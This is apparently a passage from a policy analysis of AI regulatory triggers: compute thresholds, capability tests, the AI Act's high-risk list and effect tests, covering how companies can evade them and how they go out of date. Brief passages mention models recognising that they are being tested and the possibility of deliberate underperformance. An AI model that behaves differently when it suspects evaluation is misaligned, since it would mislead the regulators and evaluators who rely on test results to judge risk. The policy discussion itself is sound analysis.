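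These findings are about models' behavior, not their capabilities. The 96% figure shows that a model may often suspect it is being tested, but it doesn't show that the model deliberately underperforms to hide an ability.

### Which trigger is hardest to avoid

In practice, a capability threshold is among the easiest triggers to avoid without reducing the risk, as long as the company that would pay for the safeguards also designs and runs the tests. In principle it is the hardest, because a model that really can't help anyone make a weapon doesn't need safeguards against that. A compute figure is easier to check against bills and equipment, but a developer can stay below the threshold honestly and still build a dangerous model.

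A company can't easily avoid an effect test by changing its product's description, because the applicant has lost the loan whatever the lender calls its software. The test's main weakness is that a company can avoid it by adding a nominal human reviewer. Adding a reviewer doesn't take a product off a use list like the AI Act's, but a misleading description might keep it off until an authority notices.

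### Comparing the remedies

Anti-circumvention rules take little effort to adopt and remove some excuses, such as the claim that a ranking tool is really three harmless modules, but they don't help an authority find the tool. A register makes exemptions visible so that a journalist or competitor can question them, but only if the provider has admitted that it needs an exemption.

Audits and outside testing can uncover things a company hasn't disclosed, so they are better at catching deliberate gaming. They also cost more and can be done badly. New York City, for example, did a poor job of checking employers' published bias audits. For AI developers, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, choose their own criteria and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.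 But only the highest of their four assurance levels would rule out serious deception by the company, and that level isn't feasible yet.

The French research suggests how to measure which remedies work. Askenazy and colleagues detected false reporting by comparing firms' declarations with records that firms couldn't easily manipulate. A regulator could do the same with training compute. Suppose developers report figures for 200 models, and the overall pattern suggests that about six should fall just below 10^25 FLOP. If 15 do, chance is an unlikely explanation. The regulator could then check those 15 reports against cloud bills and electricity use to distinguish developers that stopped training early from those that underreported their compute.

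An experiment could show whether the prospect of inspection improves self-classification under the AI Act. Suppose 400 providers claim an exemption, and authorities tell a randomly chosen 200 to expect an inspection within a year. If 50 of those providers withdraw their claims and only ten of the others do, the prospect of inspection probably caused about 40 withdrawals. Inspectors would still need to examine these systems, because some providers might have given up exemptions they deserved. They would also need to search the market for unregistered products, because the experiment would miss any company that used a misleading description to avoid registering.

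For capability thresholds, a regulator could give independent teams a random sample of the models that developers had placed below the threshold, with more time and computing power than the developers had used. If the teams found that four of 20 models exceeded the threshold, the original tests were too weak. If they found none, the developers' results would be more credible but not conclusive, because a model might have recognised both times that it was being tested. For alignment tests, researchers could also compare a model's test results with records of its real work, if customers' privacy allowed it and the tasks were similar enough.

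## How each trigger goes out of date

A trigger can stop working even if every company reports honestly, because the technology changes while the law stays the same. This is easiest to see with a compute threshold, since the same number of calculations produces a more capable model every year.

### What happens to a fixed 10^25 threshold

Developers keep finding ways to build an equally good model with less compute, but estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about threefold a year, based on the falling cost of running openly available models at a given level of performance, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* finds that two other estimates are close to this, with the compute required halving every six to eight months.

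Other estimates are much higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year when later training stages are included, and an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, but a commenter on the LessWrong version objects that a few inefficiently trained models, such as Grok 3, drive that result.

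The table shows how much compute a developer would need after three years to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP now. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for renting the chips, and on the assumption that chips keep delivering 49% more performance per dollar each year, the recent rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years | Chip rental |
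|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $264,000 |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | $78,000 |
| 10× | 10^22 FLOP | $2,100 |
| 50× | 8 × 10^19 FLOP | $17 |

The last row is a good reason to doubt that a fiftyfold gain could continue for three years. But even with a twofold gain, the model would be far below the AI Act's threshold. With a tenfold gain, it would be below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. A small developer might not get the full benefit, because Epoch AI finds that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones.

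The compute used for the most advanced models has been growing fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. A fixed compute threshold meant to identify the most advanced models therefore becomes over-inclusive, catching more and more models that are well behind them. If the threshold is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability, it becomes under-inclusive, because smaller training runs can produce that ability.

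Both kinds of drift have already begun. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability score, and in 2026 two Chinese models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP scored about as well as Grok 4:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148 |
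| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 150 |

The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the last three scores are too close to rank with confidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could also exceed the legal threshold, because the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data and Epoch AI does not. The presumption of systemic risk covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet but may not cover two more capable models. If not, the Commission would have to designate them individually.

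### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that probably took less but might not have. Two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). The newest models on the list date from mid-2025. Grok 4, released that July, brings the number above 10^26 to three, and Epoch AI describes it as the largest known training run.

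The real numbers are almost certainly higher. Epoch AI has published no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026, because developers now disclose so little. When a developer doesn't disclose enough, Epoch AI often estimates compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. These estimates are reasonable for counting models, but they assume that compute predicts capability, so they can't be used to test whether it still does.

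Forecasts of how many models will exceed a threshold also vary widely. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios) and over 200 by 2030. For 10^25, projections by Erben and colleagues for the year to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007. The AI Office would need a much larger budget to supervise 2,007 models than 25. The Commission should now be able to count the models instead of guessing, since providers have to notify it.

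### Compute spent after training

A model can also become more capable without more training if it spends longer on each question. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token. A 500-token answer takes 10^14 operations. If the model first works through five million tokens of reasoning, trying different approaches and checking them, the answer takes about 10^18 operations, or 10,000 times as many, even though the training compute is the same.

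Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1. OpenAI probably built o1 by training GPT-4o to reason step by step, which probably added less than 10% to the training compute. This extra training, combined with longer thinking, raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%. Tools such as web search and programming software can improve results further without adding to training compute.

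Training compute can even fall from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because the company focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass might take only 10^24 if it could make repeated attempts or reason for longer. The paper finds that the AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach all leave out the compute used when a model is run.

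Adding this compute to the total wouldn't work, because the total would then measure how much people use the model rather than how dangerous it is. If 100 million people each got 5,000 tokens a day from the model in the example, it would use 10^23 operations a day and pass 10^25 in 100 days, even if it only wrote emails.

It would make more sense to test a model with as much computing power as an attacker could afford, but the test would need repeating because that amount keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

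### Tests that models outgrow

A capability threshold avoids some of this drift because it depends on what a model can do, however the developer trained it. "Significantly help someone make a weapon" will mean much the same in 2030 as it does now, but the tests that companies use to apply those words go out of date much faster.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes corrections made after an audit, so the two scores may not cover identical problems. Even so, within 14 months a test that almost every model failed could no longer separate the best models.

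METR found a similar pace in its November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The length of task that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. A company that updated its tests every January could start with ten-hour tasks and need 100-hour tasks by December. Tasks that long are expensive to write and to try out on people.

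A test that has become too easy still provides some protection if the company must apply safeguards unless it can rule out the danger. A model with a nearly perfect score then gets the safeguards, as Claude Opus 4 did when Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had reached the weapons threshold. But the score can't show how far above the threshold the model is, which matters when a framework has two levels, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, and the second requires much more expensive safeguards.

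Comparisons with a control group can come to understate risk as freely available models improve. In Anthropic's weapons-plan trial, Claude Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 percentage points, from 25% to 63%. If a free downloadable model later raised the control group's score to 55%, the same trial would show a difference of only eight points, even though a would-be attacker would be just as well equipped. Companies could prevent this by keeping the original comparison alongside the new one.

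### How companies have changed their own thresholds

Companies have revised their safety frameworks repeatedly since 2023, in both directions:

| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion, and reduced four risk levels to two | Narrower and redefined |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser |
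| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation | Broader |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaced its 2023 promise to pause with plans that depend partly on competitors | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Began another rewrite after the Hugging Face break-in, and added monitoring | Tighter in practice |

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in faster than any legislature could have. But a company can loosen its thresholds just as quickly, and often has a commercial reason to. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its thresholds cover, although persuasion hadn't become less dangerous, and Google DeepMind added it the same year.

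Redefining the levels also makes it hard to compare models over time. If a company calls one model "High" under its old framework and a later model "High" under its new one, readers can't tell whether the later model is more dangerous. A company could solve this by classifying each new model under both versions for a year after a revision. If a model would have needed safeguards under the old version but not the new one, the public could ask why.

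### A list written for single-purpose software

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't depend on how powerful AI is, so creditworthiness checks will stay on it however much models improve. The annual review under Article 112 and the Commission's power to amend the list under Article 7 are meant to keep it current. The Commission can remove a use only if it finds both that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it won't reduce the overall level of protection.

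The European Commission described these powers in its draft guidelines of May 2026 but did not mention having used them. The high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, so there has been little experience to base a change on.

General-purpose assistants, especially AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, are a bigger problem than missing entries. Suppose a manager asks an agent to "deal with my inbox", which contains 60 job applications. The agent sorts them by how promising they look and drafts 50 rejections. Nobody intended it to do recruitment, but it has screened job applicants, which the list is meant to cover.

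If the agent's provider advertises it for any office task, the Commission's reading would probably make it high-risk, even when it is arranging a birthday lunch. If the provider clearly and consistently excludes recruitment, the agent may stay off the high-risk list. The manager's employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the agent's intended purpose, though it is debatable whether a vague request about an inbox changes that purpose.

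One solution would be to attach some duties to the action instead of the product. The agent could ask for confirmation before evaluating a job applicant, and the employer would have to notify the applicant if it chose to go ahead. This would move the AI Act closer to Colorado's approach. The requirements on training data would still be needed, because they have to apply before anyone uses the agent.

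### Old wording and late answers

Supporters of an effect test can fairly say that its wording ages best. The phrase "significantly affects" has been in European law since 1995, before ride-hailing apps existed, and courts have applied it to Uber's drivers.

An effect test can also adjust to changes in people's lives without an amendment. If software had closed someone's AI assistant account in 2023, they might have lost a convenient way to write emails. In 2026, a self-employed translator who does all her work through such an account could lose her income if software closed it. A court could reasonably call the second closure significant and the first trivial. A list would cover the translator only if it included AI accounts.

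A trigger's meaning can change even if nobody votes to amend its wording. The cases about phone contracts and solar panels suggest a lower threshold than the strictest wording in the Working Party's 2017 guidelines. An organisation that followed the guidelines carefully could learn years later that the law had covered its decisions all along.

Legal rulings also take years. The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in SCHUFA, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply, and the Dutch fine for Uber's automatic deactivations came four years after they ended. The SCHUFA judgment is still useful because credit scores work much as they did in 2018, but a ruling now on an AI agent from 2021 would cover a product that nobody sells any more.

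Waiting also harms the people affected. If an unclear type of decision affects 50,000 people a year and a court takes five years to rule that it is significant, 250,000 people will have gone without an explanation or a human review by then, and many will have lost the records they would need to complain. Open wording is therefore a poor way to settle common cases, which a regulator can identify in guidance within months, but it remains useful as a backstop for harms nobody foresaw.

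### Four ways to update a trigger

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | A formula moves the threshold automatically | The formula may follow the wrong thing |
| Expert review | A panel or agency recommends or makes changes | It needs skilled staff, and developers can't predict the result |
| Delegated act | The Commission changes part of the law unless Parliament or the Council objects | It takes months and covers only some parts of the law |
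| Sunset clause | The rule expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it | Safeguards can disappear because of a political deadlock |

Before lawmakers can index a compute threshold, they have to decide what it is for. If they had indexed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations from August 2024, when the Act came into force, it would have risen fivefold a year to keep pace with the largest training runs, reaching 2.5 × 10^26 by August 2026. To keep catching the same level of capability, assuming training became three times more efficient each year, it would instead have fallen to 1.1 × 10^24, less than 1/200 of the other figure.

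A company might also influence an index. One option Erben and colleagues consider is setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If a company announced a run of 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and the duties would no longer apply to any model trained with less compute than that.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that expert panels lower the threshold when a model matches an earlier one with less compute. This would respond to the drift that matters most for dangerous abilities. But if the rule were applied mechanically, a threshold of 10^25 would fall to about 1.2 × 10^23, because Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about an 86th of the compute. By May 2025, Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, many of them old and harmless.

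Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and use other tools for capable models that need little compute. They prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body to reviews on fixed dates, because the body can respond to a sudden breakthrough and its staff gain experience. Since a training run typically takes two to six months, regulators could make changes less disruptive by publishing the range in which they expect the threshold to move. Continuous assessment seems the best option for compute, but it assumes that the body can hire people whom AI companies would pay far more.

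An expert body also needs someone with the power to act on its advice. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission update the compute threshold by delegated act, but as Ansari points out, the article contains no formula for doing so. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26, but it is still 10^25. Epoch AI warns that a new number probably won't be enough if the training process itself keeps changing. The Commission can respond to such changes by adding or changing tests and other indicators, which the Act also allows.

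A sunset clause forces lawmakers to revisit a rule, but the safeguards could lapse if they can't agree. Colorado's legislators, for example, twice needed more time to settle their AI law. It would be safer to let exemptions expire. A provider that used the AI Act's filter, or a developer whose model had passed a capability test, would have to show every year or two that the result still held. If they didn't, the safeguards would apply.

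### Which updates are fast enough

The few past updates give mixed evidence about how quickly triggers can be revised. The United States introduced export controls based on performance thresholds for advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later. The European Union, under pressure from a deadline, took about eight months to pass its 2026 amendments to the AI Act through the ordinary legislative process. After the Commission drafts a delegated act, the period for objections alone can take three to six months. In six months, the compute used for the largest training runs roughly doubles, and the length of task that AI can complete roughly triples.

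To judge whether any of these methods is fast enough, researchers would need to know, for each past update, when evidence first showed that the trigger was out of date, when the new version took effect, what the old version missed or wrongly caught in between, and whether lawmakers later had to reverse the change. Suppose five dangerous models a year fall below a compute threshold. An expert body that corrects the threshold in four months misses one or two models, while a procedure that takes 18 months misses seven or eight. If the expert body also makes twice as many bad changes, the slower procedure might still be better for lending or recruitment, where companies need stable rules and people can appeal.

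The Commission could start this record with its own decisions. Every six months, it could publish how many models below 10^25 FLOP it had designated as a systemic risk, and how many above 10^25 it had accepted as posing no such risk. These are the models wrongly excluded or included by the threshold. A rise in wrongly excluded models would be a reason to lower the threshold or add another test, and a rise in wrongly included models would be a reason to raise it.
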